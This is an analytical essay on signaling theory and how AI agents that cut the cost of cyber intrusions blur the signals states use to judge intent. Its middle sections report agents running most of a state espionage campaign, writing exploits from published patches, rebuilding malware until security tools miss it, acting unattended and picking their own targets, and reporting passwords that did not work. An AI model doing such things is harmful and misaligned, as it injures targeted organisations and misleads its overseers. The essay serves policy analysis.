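# How cheap hostile acts by AI agents weaken the signals states use to read intent

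## How states read intent from costly actions

In international relations, signaling theory explains how governments convey what they want and how other governments decide whether to believe them. Its central claim is that an action is good evidence of an intention when a state without that intention would have lost too much by taking it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for markets in which one side knows more than the other, such as job markets where employers cannot see how able an applicant is. Political scientists then used it to explain deterrence, crises and the outbreak of war.

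Theorists who explained how states read intent from costly actions had in mind acts such as moving armies and signing treaties, which people order and carry out. Some hostile acts now involve AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser or code to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Given a goal such as finding weaknesses in a computer network, an agent chooses most of the intermediate steps itself, and a person may never review each one. Judging how these agents affect the way states read intent requires first understanding how the theory applies to ordinary acts of state.

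### Why a government cannot simply say what it wants

The theory starts by asking why states go to war at all. Because fighting is expensive, there should always be some settlement beforehand that both sides would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two parties who dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting over it (the figures are illustrative). If each has an even chance of winning, the fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

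A similar gap can open when the two sides agree about who would win but one misjudges the other's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses or fight over an issue. Talking should close the gap, so Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

A state gains by exaggerating what it would fight for. In Fearon's model, state A can seize as much of a disputed asset as it likes, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Before A moves, B may announce which interests it would fight for. If A seized less after some announcements than after others, B would make whichever one led to the smallest seizure, whether or not it meant to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. So A seizes the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Political scientists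 call such a message cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off, whether it is true or false. Fearon allows for exceptions. Governments that repeatedly meet over similar disputes may have a reputation to protect, and in some other kinds of bargaining such messages do carry information.

The July crisis of 1914 fits the model well. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told Germany's ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it did little to change minds in Berlin. Jagow, the German secretary of state, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same thing even if it had no intention of fighting.

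States also have reasons to hide their strength or aims. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought their army was almost certain to beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew things about its own army, and about Russian weakness in the region, that might have made Russia more willing to compromise. But it could not use this information, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about the quality of its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

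### Types, separating and pooling

Game theorists use the term "type" for what a state privately knows about itself, such as whether it is resolved. Other states cannot see its type, so they have to infer it from what the state does by asking which types would have acted that way.

Suppose someone threatens after a quarrel to move out. One type of person making that threat really will leave, and another only wants to win the argument. Neither loses anything by saying the words, so the partner cannot tell from them which type is speaking. The types pool, meaning that they act alike and the act reveals nothing. Now suppose packed suitcases are standing in the hall, a detail taken from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020). A person who is leaving has to pack anyway and loses nothing by doing it early. A bluffer spends an hour packing and another unpacking, and also looks foolish.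 If that is enough to deter bluffers, the types separate, meaning that they act differently and the act reveals the type.

Mobilising troops is the standard military example. A government in a border dispute calls up its reserves and moves divisions towards the frontier. It has to pay and feed the soldiers, it loses their work at home, and it runs some risk that the crisis turns into a war. For a government that would fight over the border, these burdens may be worth bearing if mobilising persuades the rival to give way. A government that would back down under pressure gains less, since the rival may stand firm and it will have borne the burdens for nothing. When the burdens are heavy enough that only a government willing to fight would mobilise, the rival can tell the two kinds of government apart.

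However, the burden of mobilising has to fall within a certain range. If it were very small, both governments would mobilise, and if it were ruinous, neither would. In both cases, the rival would learn nothing. The range depends on how much each type of government wants the border.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything, as with the traveller who had to pack anyway. An action therefore conveys intent when a state without that intent would find it too costly to take, regardless of the total spent. Usually some bluffers take the action anyway, so the observer can judge intent more accurately but not with certainty.

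A costly signal does not necessarily make war less likely. Fearon points out that actions that create a real risk of war are a good way to tell resolved states from less resolved ones, because a resolved state fears war less. A government may therefore run that risk deliberately so that others believe it.

The standard models make the questionable assumption that a state's type is fixed. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that decision-makers get replaced, and those who stay can change their minds. A signal that accurately reflects the current government's intentions can therefore be a poor guide to the next government's.

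### Four kinds of cost

The idea that a state gains credibility by limiting its own freedom is older than these models. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s used game theory to study how the United States could make its threats to defend distant interests believable. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) turned the idea into a theory of what leaders do in crises. It models a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, which political scientists call an audience cost, and this damage grows as the public confrontation goes on.

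*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost. A state incurs a sunk cost when it sends the signal, whatever happens later. Burning money would be the pure case, but real examples are scarce. Tying hands means creating a cost that the state incurs only if it later breaks its word, as when a president promises on television to defend an ally and would look weak or incompetent by failing to. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of cost, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though doing so carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs. Fearon treated the absence of bluffing as a puzzle as much as a finding, since real leaders do sometimes bluff.

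Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in both timing and conditionality. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately and unconditionally, but a tied-hands cost later and only if some condition is met. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of cost, two of which nobody had treated separately.

Installment costs fall due in the future whether or not anyone challenges the state. Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the US must also guard it, service the weapons and pay the specialists for years, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one base. Observers have to predict whether these payments will continue. Since a government may stop paying, the signal may need some other commitment to make it credible.

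Reducible costs are costs that the state incurs now and can recover or offset by doing what it threatened to do. Examples include the packed suitcases, bomb shelters, and moving civilians away from a disputed border, all of which are useful only if there is a war. When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also announced that the families of American personnel were leaving the Guantanamo base. A few days later, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. This was among the last reports Khrushchev received before writing the letter that proposed a peaceful settlement. Both steps made a war less painful for the United States to begin, though they did little to help it win one.

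Most real signals mix these kinds. Textbooks usually class mobilisation as a sunk cost, because the money spent can't be recovered. But mobilisation also improves the state's chances if war comes, which makes backing down less attractive, and it happens in public, so a leader who sends the troops home may suffer politically. Kennedy's blockade cost money to set up, would have embarrassed him if he had lifted it for nothing, and committed the navy to what he told Americans might be many months of effort.

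### Whether observers respond to cost as the theory predicts

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost. The cost was set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

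| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later | It never has to pay | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more credible than free ones, although the increase for installment costs was small enough to be due to chance. At the low level, only reducible costs helped, while sunk costs, tying hands and installment costs did no better than a free threat. Quek reads this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a sender who could have taken on a larger cost but chose a small one may look half-hearted. The ratings are safer to compare along a row than down a column, because the free threats already scored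 anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how the question described them.

Ordinary Americans may not judge signals the way a foreign ministry does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put similar questions to members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands shaped their judgements of resolve. But the politicians' judgements varied considerably, and their general outlook on foreign policy predicted the differences better than their military or political experience did. A hawk and a dove may therefore reach different estimates of a state's resolve from the same mobilisation.

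Other evidence is less favorable to the theory. In earlier experiments where participants played for money, Quek found that senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that receivers gave way equally often with or without the signal. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises for audience costs and found hardly any sign that they had mattered. So the theory is probably best taken as an account of what a careful observer could infer from an action, though actual observers do so unevenly.

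### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote before most of these models existed, instead divided the evidence into signals and indices in his 1970 book on images in international relations. Signals are statements or actions whose meaning depends on an open or tacit understanding among the parties. Indices are statements or actions that observers treat as evidence in themselves, believing them to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote these definitions in a memorial roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

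Recalling an ambassador is a signal in this sense. It expresses displeasure only because diplomats agree that it does, and a government can do it whether or not it is displeased. Building shelters for civilians is closer to an index, because it can reveal a state's intentions even if the state doesn't mean it as a message. Carl Spaatz, a chief of staff of the US Air Force, thought it could be one of the most significant indicators of what the Soviet Union intended.

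Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, matches Jervis's signals to cheap talk and his indices to costly signals. The match is rough, since Jervis himself saw that a signal becomes believable when something costly comes with it. An index, in turn, works only as long as observers believe it is linked to intent. A government that learns which indices its rival watches can try to exploit that belief by producing them deliberately, a kind of manipulation Jervis wrote about.

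A sender chooses a signal to influence someone, whereas an index may be a by-product of preparations, a habit or a slip. Observers draw conclusions from both and do not always know which they are looking at. In a brief on AI policy, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that some modern signals are unintentional and that officials can misread intentional ones.

### Resolve and reassurance

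So far the sender has wanted to look dangerous, but often a state wants to signal that it does not intend to attack, which is called reassurance. States need reassurance because of the security dilemma, in which whatever a state does to make itself safer makes its neighbours less safe. Two states that want only to be left alone can frighten each other into an arms race, and each would gain by proving that it is harmless.

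Yoder argues that the methods states use to show resolve mostly do not work for reassurance, mainly because reassuring a rival requires sacrifices even from honest states. A resolved state that makes a public threat expects to carry it out, so it does not expect to suffer the penalty for breaking its word. That penalty falls only on bluffers. The best-known ways to reassure a rival are to cut one's own forces, pass up easy expansion, accept arms control on unfavourable terms, or buy defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. Each of these is a sacrifice for a peaceful state, because it may have other enemies and because the rival it is trying to calm might turn out to be the aggressor.

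Strong reassurance is dangerous even for honest states, so they tend to send weak reassurance instead. But hostile states can easily copy weak reassurance, which leaves the observer still unable to tell the two apart.

Tying hands works less well for assurances than for threats. Voters who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may be content when the leader breaks a promise of restraint to a rival. In experiments, audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Good behaviour by a rising power is also weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a hostile power has good reason to behave well until it is strong. Yoder thinks this is why American observers in the early 2000s struggled to judge China's intentions.

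Reassurance is still possible, as Yoder says, but a state trying to show that it meant no harm starts from a worse position than one trying to show resolve. Most states in a crisis have to do some of both. Schelling observed that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" carries an implicit promise not to shoot if the target stops. If the target doesn't believe that promise, it has no reason to stop.

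### Escalation, thresholds and mild acts

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. It is seldom gradual, because the parties attach special meaning to certain lines, such as the first shot, the first death, or the crossing of a border. A threshold is a line that, once crossed, leads at least one side to treat the conflict as different and more serious, and to respond accordingly.

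Thresholds cause trouble when the two sides draw them in different places. In late July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that France and Britain might back Russia "perhaps without really believing that for us mobilization means war". Germany treated mobilisation as the threshold, but Britain or France might have seen it as another bluff. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side crosses a line it did not see or did not mean to cross.

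Choosing a mild act can carry information, just as choosing a harsh one can. Suppose a state could have sunk a ship but only shadowed it, or could have shut down a power grid but only explored its control systems. A rival may reason that a state bent on war would have taken the harsher option, and so read the milder act as restraint. This is another form of reassurance, in which the state gives up an opportunity, and it appears on Yoder's list as declining to expand when expansion would be easy. The inference holds only if the harsher act was available, the rival knows that it was, and a more hostile state would have wanted to use it. The inference rests on theory, because the experiments described above tested threats of war, not how people read an attack that could have been worse.

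A mild act can also be read as a sign of weakness. Yoder, following Fearon, notes that where signals of resolve cost an honest sender nothing, a limited signal conveys a lack of resolve, since a resolved state would have sent the largest one it could. Kennedy's blockade can be read either way. It looks restrained next to bombing the missile sites, which his advisers had discussed. But Jervis thought that it could have been a bluff and that it gave no strong proof of what Kennedy was prepared to do.

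The same ambiguity applies to what strategists call a probe, a limited hostile act that tests defences or reactions, such as an intrusion into a computer network that does no damage. The targeted government knows that the intruder stopped. To judge intent, it also has to work out whether the intruder could have gone further, and what the intruder would have given up or risked by doing so.

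## Which costs of a hostile act AI agents lower

A government that breaks into a foreign network needs skilled people, time to prepare, and money for computers and software. It may also put its own personnel in danger. If the target discovers the intrusion, the government can lose its access, and if the target identifies the government as responsible, it may punish it.

Labour, preparation and equipment are sunk costs, which the government bears even if nobody notices the intrusion. Lost access and punishment come only after discovery. AI agents have greatly reduced the sunk costs, at least for attacks on weakly defended networks, but there is little evidence that they have reduced the costs of being discovered.

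### Skilled labour

Sophisticated cyberattacks used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of expert labour, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS linked this to the fairly modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that expert labour has been the main limit on what states could achieve through cyberattacks. Strategists have long expected these attacks to have broad and lasting effects, but states have almost always used them for narrower, tactical purposes. According to Sulmeyer, this is because attackers could not confidently predict an operation's effects, complicated secrecy rules hindered them, and they could not assemble enough experts to attack at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three, but above all to relieve the shortage of experts.

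Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence from a real operation. It describes how, in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take.

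In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At the midpoints of these ranges, one person could keep about 25 such attacks going at once if approving them were the only human work. But people also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The 80–90% figure also leaves out some human work, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams afterwards.

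False results may be a shrinking problem. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), AI-written reports of imaginary bugs flooded projects that reward people for finding flaws in 2025, but by 2026 the open-source software project Curl was receiving more reports of real vulnerabilities than it had before AI tools arrived.

Agents have also improved quickly in tests. Just Security reports that on expert-level hacking challenges set by the security firm Irregular, the best models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and 60% by late 2025. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network without human help. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the same attack would take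 a human expert about 20 hours.

However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened and actively defended network (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026). Companies have since released stronger models, so the best agents today can probably do more. But the tests give no reason to think that the labour needed to attack a well-defended target has fallen as much as the labour needed to attack an easy one.

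### Preparation time

Mittelsteadt and colleagues say preparing to attack a hardened target takes months. Attackers have to research the target, set up servers and write exploits, code that uses a software flaw to get in or take control. Staying hidden in the network can take months more.

Agents have clearly reduced the time it takes to write exploits. When a company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix. This used to require people skilled in reverse engineering, the scarce skill of working out how a program functions from its finished code. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits by itself from 8 of 18 recent fixes to the Firefox browser. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

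Intrusions can also move fast once they begin. The security company Trend Micro found that one group used an agent to help it break into six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026. An attack on Taiwan's government lasted four days, from 1 to 4 July 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, which describes the operator as suspected of links to China. The attackers built their system from eight open-source AI models. TechRadar reports that they compromised 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The system corrected its own mistakes and changed its approach during the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

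The intrusions lasted nine days and four days, but the attackers may have prepared for much longer. Some preparation also needs physical equipment. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. The attackers behind Triton, which targeted the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant, accidentally shut the plant down twice, which led to their discovery. An agent can quickly write code for such an attack, but it cannot easily learn how the machinery will react.

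### Money

Several testers have measured what agents cost to run. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write exploits for QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Anthropic had its Opus 4.6 model try to write an exploit for a web browser flaw. AISI measured the cost of attempts at its 32-step network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, attacked Firefox using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

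| Test | Computing cost | What made the task easier than a real operation |
|---|---|---|
| Heelan: one difficult QuickJS exploit | About $50 for the successful run, or $150 counting all four agents running in parallel | QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of a major browser |
| Anthropic: browser exploit | About $4,000 for several hundred attempts, of which two succeeded | The test browser lacked some normal security features |
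| AISI: one attempt at the simulated network | About $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro | The network had no active defenders |
| Epoch AI: Firefox exploit | About $1,000 for each Firefox release | The published fix pointed to the flaw |

At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the 20 hours of human expert work in AISI's simulated network would cost $2,000. An attempt with Opus 4.6 cost $85, but that bought only part of the attack, since no model completed the network before Mythos Preview. DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper still, but it got less far than GLM-5.2. The savings are clearer for smaller jobs. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

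These figures cover only computing, and a real operation also has to pay for staff and servers. Some attackers, however, do not pay for the computing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### How the capability spreads

As attacks require fewer resources, smaller states and private groups can attempt ones that once took a large intelligence agency. How soon they can do so depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model cannot monitor its use or withdraw it after release.

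These models are about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026, is six to seven months. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the higher October figure does not mean the gap grew.

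AISI warned in July that it could not tell whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump closed models had made in April. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came third in the company's own comparison of how well models write exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). If the gap between open-weight and closed models stays about the same, a state that gains a new ability from a closed model can expect others to have it about six months later.

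Anthropic found the method of the September 2025 campaign in use among every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker with stolen AI keys, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators can therefore no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a state was behind it.

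Attackers who broke into Thailand's finance ministry used Hermes, a free open-source AI agent, and let it run commands without waiting for a person's approval. Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko (2026) found the attackers' files on an open server, as they report in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. The agent explored the ministry's network, searched its files and looked for ways to gain more control, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. The attackers had reached several systems and stolen login details, but the researchers saw no sign that they had taken other data. The activity dated back to at least mid-to-late June 2026, and the researchers told Thai authorities on 15 July. The ministry had not publicly acknowledged the intrusion when The Record reported it.

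Attacks by agents can still fail. In another case involving Hermes, the agent chose its own targets and launched attacks after a single human instruction. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) reports that ordinary, well-configured security settings stopped the attacks.

### Risk to personnel

Agents do little to reduce the danger hackers face, because most hackers already worked from the safety of their own country. In theory, an operation with fewer people should give a rival fewer people to identify, charge or recruit, but none of the investigations measured this. The people who remain still leave traces. For example, Anthropic learned the online alias of an operator in a Russian espionage group that had automated most of its work. When a network has no outside connection, someone usually has to carry a device to it, which an agent cannot do.

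Cheap drones have a similar effect on physical attacks. They can replace much more expensive aircraft and missiles, and they put no pilot at risk. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones, launched from trucks inside Russia, to destroy bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons. The drones cost far less than the bombers, but Ukraine spent many months preparing and needed people to get the drones close to the bases. Drones also leave wreckage, and a state that uses them still risks retaliation.

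### Access that discovery destroys

An attacker inside a network can keep spying, or keep the option of sabotage, only until the defenders notice. They can then close the stolen accounts, remove the malware and fix the flaw. If the software's maker publishes the fix, the same exploit may stop working against every other target. States therefore have a reason not to use valuable access for anything visible, because they may lose it.

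Agents do not prevent this loss, but they can make some of what an attacker loses easier to replace. Anthropic linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, security researchers' name for a Russian state hacking group. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers may now, in theory, be able to replace their tools faster than defenders can block them.

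New malware does not restore access to a lost account, however. If an agent can break into a similar company next week, the attacker loses little by being discovered and has little reason to be careful. But a way into a guarded military network might have taken a year of work and the help of an insider, and discovery would waste all of it.

Agents may lose access sooner than human hackers would. Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. This disadvantage matters most in long espionage operations. Just Security gives the example of the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people. AISI's tests cannot show whether an agent could hide for that long, since setting off an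 alarm carried no penalty.

In the September 2025 campaign, sustained activity on Anthropic's service eventually exposed the group. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers avoids detection by Anthropic but still has to hide from the target's defenders.

### Punishment

A government that identifies its attacker can respond with sanctions, criminal charges, the expulsion of diplomats or an attack of its own. These hurt the attacker no less when an agent did the hacking. Agents could reduce the punishment an attacking state expects only by making that state harder to identify, and the evidence so far on whether they do is mixed.

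In several cases, using an agent gave investigators more evidence. Trend Micro could read the conversations between the attackers in Mexico and their agent because the attackers had left them on a poorly secured server. In the case where the agent chose its own targets, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could see the whole operation after the agent accidentally exposed its operator's files. These cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are, since careful ones are less likely to appear in public reports.

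Investigators also could not tell from the files which government, if any, had ordered the attack. In Thailand, the researchers suspected that the operators spoke Chinese but named no group. In Taiwan, the Israeli security firm Dream recovered 1,395 files but did not link the attack to a state, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

Suppose an operation has sunk costs of $2 million for labour and equipment. The attacker also has a 50% chance of losing access worth $1 million and a 10% chance of suffering punishment worth $10 million. The expected cost is $3.5 million ($2 million + $0.5 million + $1 million). If agents cut only the sunk costs, by 90%, the expected cost falls to $1.7 million, of which $1.5 million depends on discovery.

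A state may also attack more targets if operations are cheaper, which gives it more chances to be caught. If each of 30 targets independently had a 10% chance of identifying the attacker, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 96%. In practice, attackers reuse accounts, servers and tools, so the chances are not independent and one mistake can expose many intrusions. After Anthropic noticed the September 2025 campaign, it spent ten days mapping the operation's full extent, banning the group's accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

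## Why a cheap act says less about the state behind it

The cost of carrying out an intrusion and the consequences of getting caught have different effects on how a government judges the intruder's intent. A small model built from standard parts of signaling theory makes the difference easier to see. All of its numbers are illustrative.

### The model

Suppose one state, the challenger, demands that another, the target, give up a disputed island. To show it is serious, the challenger can break into the target's government networks. A resolved challenger will fight if the target refuses, while an unresolved one will drop the demand. The target doesn't know which type it faces, and at first it puts the chance that the challenger is resolved at 0.3.

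The target gives up the island only if it puts that chance at 0.5 or more. This would make sense if it would lose 10 in a war and 5 by giving up the island, because at even odds of war it would also lose 5 on average by refusing. Getting the island is worth 10 to a resolved challenger but only 4 to an unresolved one. If the target refuses, the challenger gets zero.

The intrusion costs the challenger C = k + pR, where k is the cost of carrying it out, p is the chance that someone holds the challenger responsible, and R is the punishment that follows. The model assumes that the target knows who broke in, even if it cannot prove it, so p affects only the expected punishment.

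| Case | Cost of the act | Who acts | Target's belief after the act | How often the target then concedes | Resolved challenger's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expensive act | 5.5 + (0.5 × 1) = 6 | Resolved only | 1 | Always | 4 |
| 2. Cheap act | 0.5 + (0.5 × 1) = 1 | Resolved always, unresolved 3 times in 7 | 0.5 | 1 time in 4 | 1.5 |
| 3. Cheap act that also yields 1.5 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 1) = 1 | Both always | 0.3 | Never | 0.5 |
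| 4. Cheap act with heavy punishment | 0.5 + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5 | Resolved only | 1 | Always | 4.5 |

### From an expensive act to a cheap one

In Case 1 the intrusion takes a large team and costs 6 in all. A resolved challenger values the island at 10, so it gains 4 if the target gives it up. An unresolved challenger would lose 2 even if the target believed it, so it does nothing. Since only resolved challengers intrude, a target that finds an intruder can be sure the challenger is resolved, and gives up the island. War never happens, because resolved challengers get what they want and unresolved ones drop the demand.

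In Case 2, AI agents carry out most of the intrusion, so k falls from 5.5 to 0.5 and the whole act costs 1. If only resolved challengers broke in, the target would believe them, and an unresolved challenger could then gain a concession worth 4 at a cost of 1, so it would break in too. If all unresolved challengers did this, the target could learn nothing about resolve from an intrusion. Its belief that the challenger is resolved would stay at 0.3, it would refuse to concede, and each bluffer would lose 1. Intrusions can still persuade the target in a stable outcome only if unresolved challengers bluff some of the time.

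Suppose 30 of 100 challengers are resolved, and all 30 break in. The target has to be undecided about whether to concede, which means that exactly half of the intrusions must come from resolved challengers. So 30 of the 70 unresolved challengers, or about 43%, must bluff.

The unresolved challengers must also do equally well by bluffing or staying quiet, or they would all choose the same one. If the target concedes with probability r, a bluff gains 4r − C on average, which is zero when r = C/4, or 1/4 here. If the target conceded more often, every unresolved challenger would bluff and the target would stop believing intrusions. If it conceded less often, none would bluff and the target could safely believe every intrusion. Wolitzky (2024) calls this kind of outcome semi-separating in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory.

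The resolved challenger now gains 10 × 1/4 − 1 = 1.5 on average, compared with 4 in Case 1. It saves 5 on the intrusion, but the target believes it much less often and refuses three times in four. When refused, the resolved challenger fights, so the overall chance of war rises from zero to 22.5% (0.3 × 0.75).

A resolved state can benefit from a fall in cost. As the cost falls from 6 to 4, bluffing is still not worthwhile, so the resolved challenger keeps the savings and its gain rises from 4 to 6. Below 4, bluffing begins, and the resolved challenger's gain becomes 1.5 × C, which shrinks as the cost falls. The share of bluffs then stays the same, but the target gives way less often. At a cost of zero it never gives way, and the intrusion is cheap talk.

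*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives a similar example about reference letters. A professor's student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and writing a strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort. The professor writes one for every strong student and half of the typical ones, and employers hire two-thirds of the students who have one. When AI cuts the effort to 1 unit, half of the typical students still get strong letters, but employers hire only one in six students who have one. The professor's average gain falls from 4/3 to 1/3.

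The professor would be better off promising never to use AI, but can't commit to that. A resolved state has the same problem. It could still assign a large team of experts, but a target that finds the intruder may not be able to tell how many people were involved.

### An act that pays for itself

In the cases so far, the intrusion had value only as a signal. In Case 3 it also brings in data worth 1.5 to either type of challenger. Each type spends 1 on the intrusion, so it gains 0.5 even if the target never concedes, and both types always break in. Because both act the same way, the target learns nothing about which type it faces. Its belief that the challenger is resolved stays at 0.3, and it refuses every time. The resolved challenger gains only 0.5, and the chance of war is 30%.

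The stolen data would not have this effect if the intrusion were expensive. In Case 1 the same data would cut the net cost from 6 to 4.5, which is still more than a concession is worth to an unresolved challenger. So agents weaken signals of resolve most when the hostile act is espionage, because the intrusion already has its own benefit. Once the cost falls below that benefit, any state with a use for the data has reason to break in.

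Like mobilisation, some intrusions are worth more to a state that expects to fight. Hidden access to an enemy's power grid might be one. Suppose this access is worth 1.5 to a resolved challenger and nothing to an unresolved one. If the intrusion costs 1, the resolved challenger gains 3 on average, twice as much as in Case 2. But an unresolved challenger still faces a cost of 1 for a chance at a concession worth 4, so it bluffs as often as before. Even if the target is right that such access is mainly useful for war, it may still not know whether the intruder would fight.

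### Partial and complete loss of information

In Case 3, the target learns nothing about the challenger's resolve from an intrusion. In Case 2, an intrusion still raises the target's belief that the challenger is resolved from 0.3 to 0.5. The target learns even more when there is no intrusion, because every resolved challenger breaks in, so one that doesn't must be unresolved.

However, a signal can still carry some information and be of no practical use to the target, as in Case 2. In Case 1, the target gives up the island 30% of the time and loses 1.5 on average. With no signal, it would always refuse, fight 30% of the time, and lose 3 on average. In Case 2, it sees an intrusion 60% of the time and then expects to lose 5 whether it gives way or refuses. It therefore loses 3 on average, the same as with no signal.

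Evidence from real markets suggests a signal often loses part of its information when it becomes easier to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that wrote letters tailored to each job. Afterwards, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%.

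Members used the tool for only about 17% of letters, but tailoring lost much of its value even in letters written without it. Employers could not tell which letters had been written with the tool, so workers who had tailored their own were also hurt. The resolved challenger in Case 2 has the same problem. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site, which probably made it harder for newcomers to get started.

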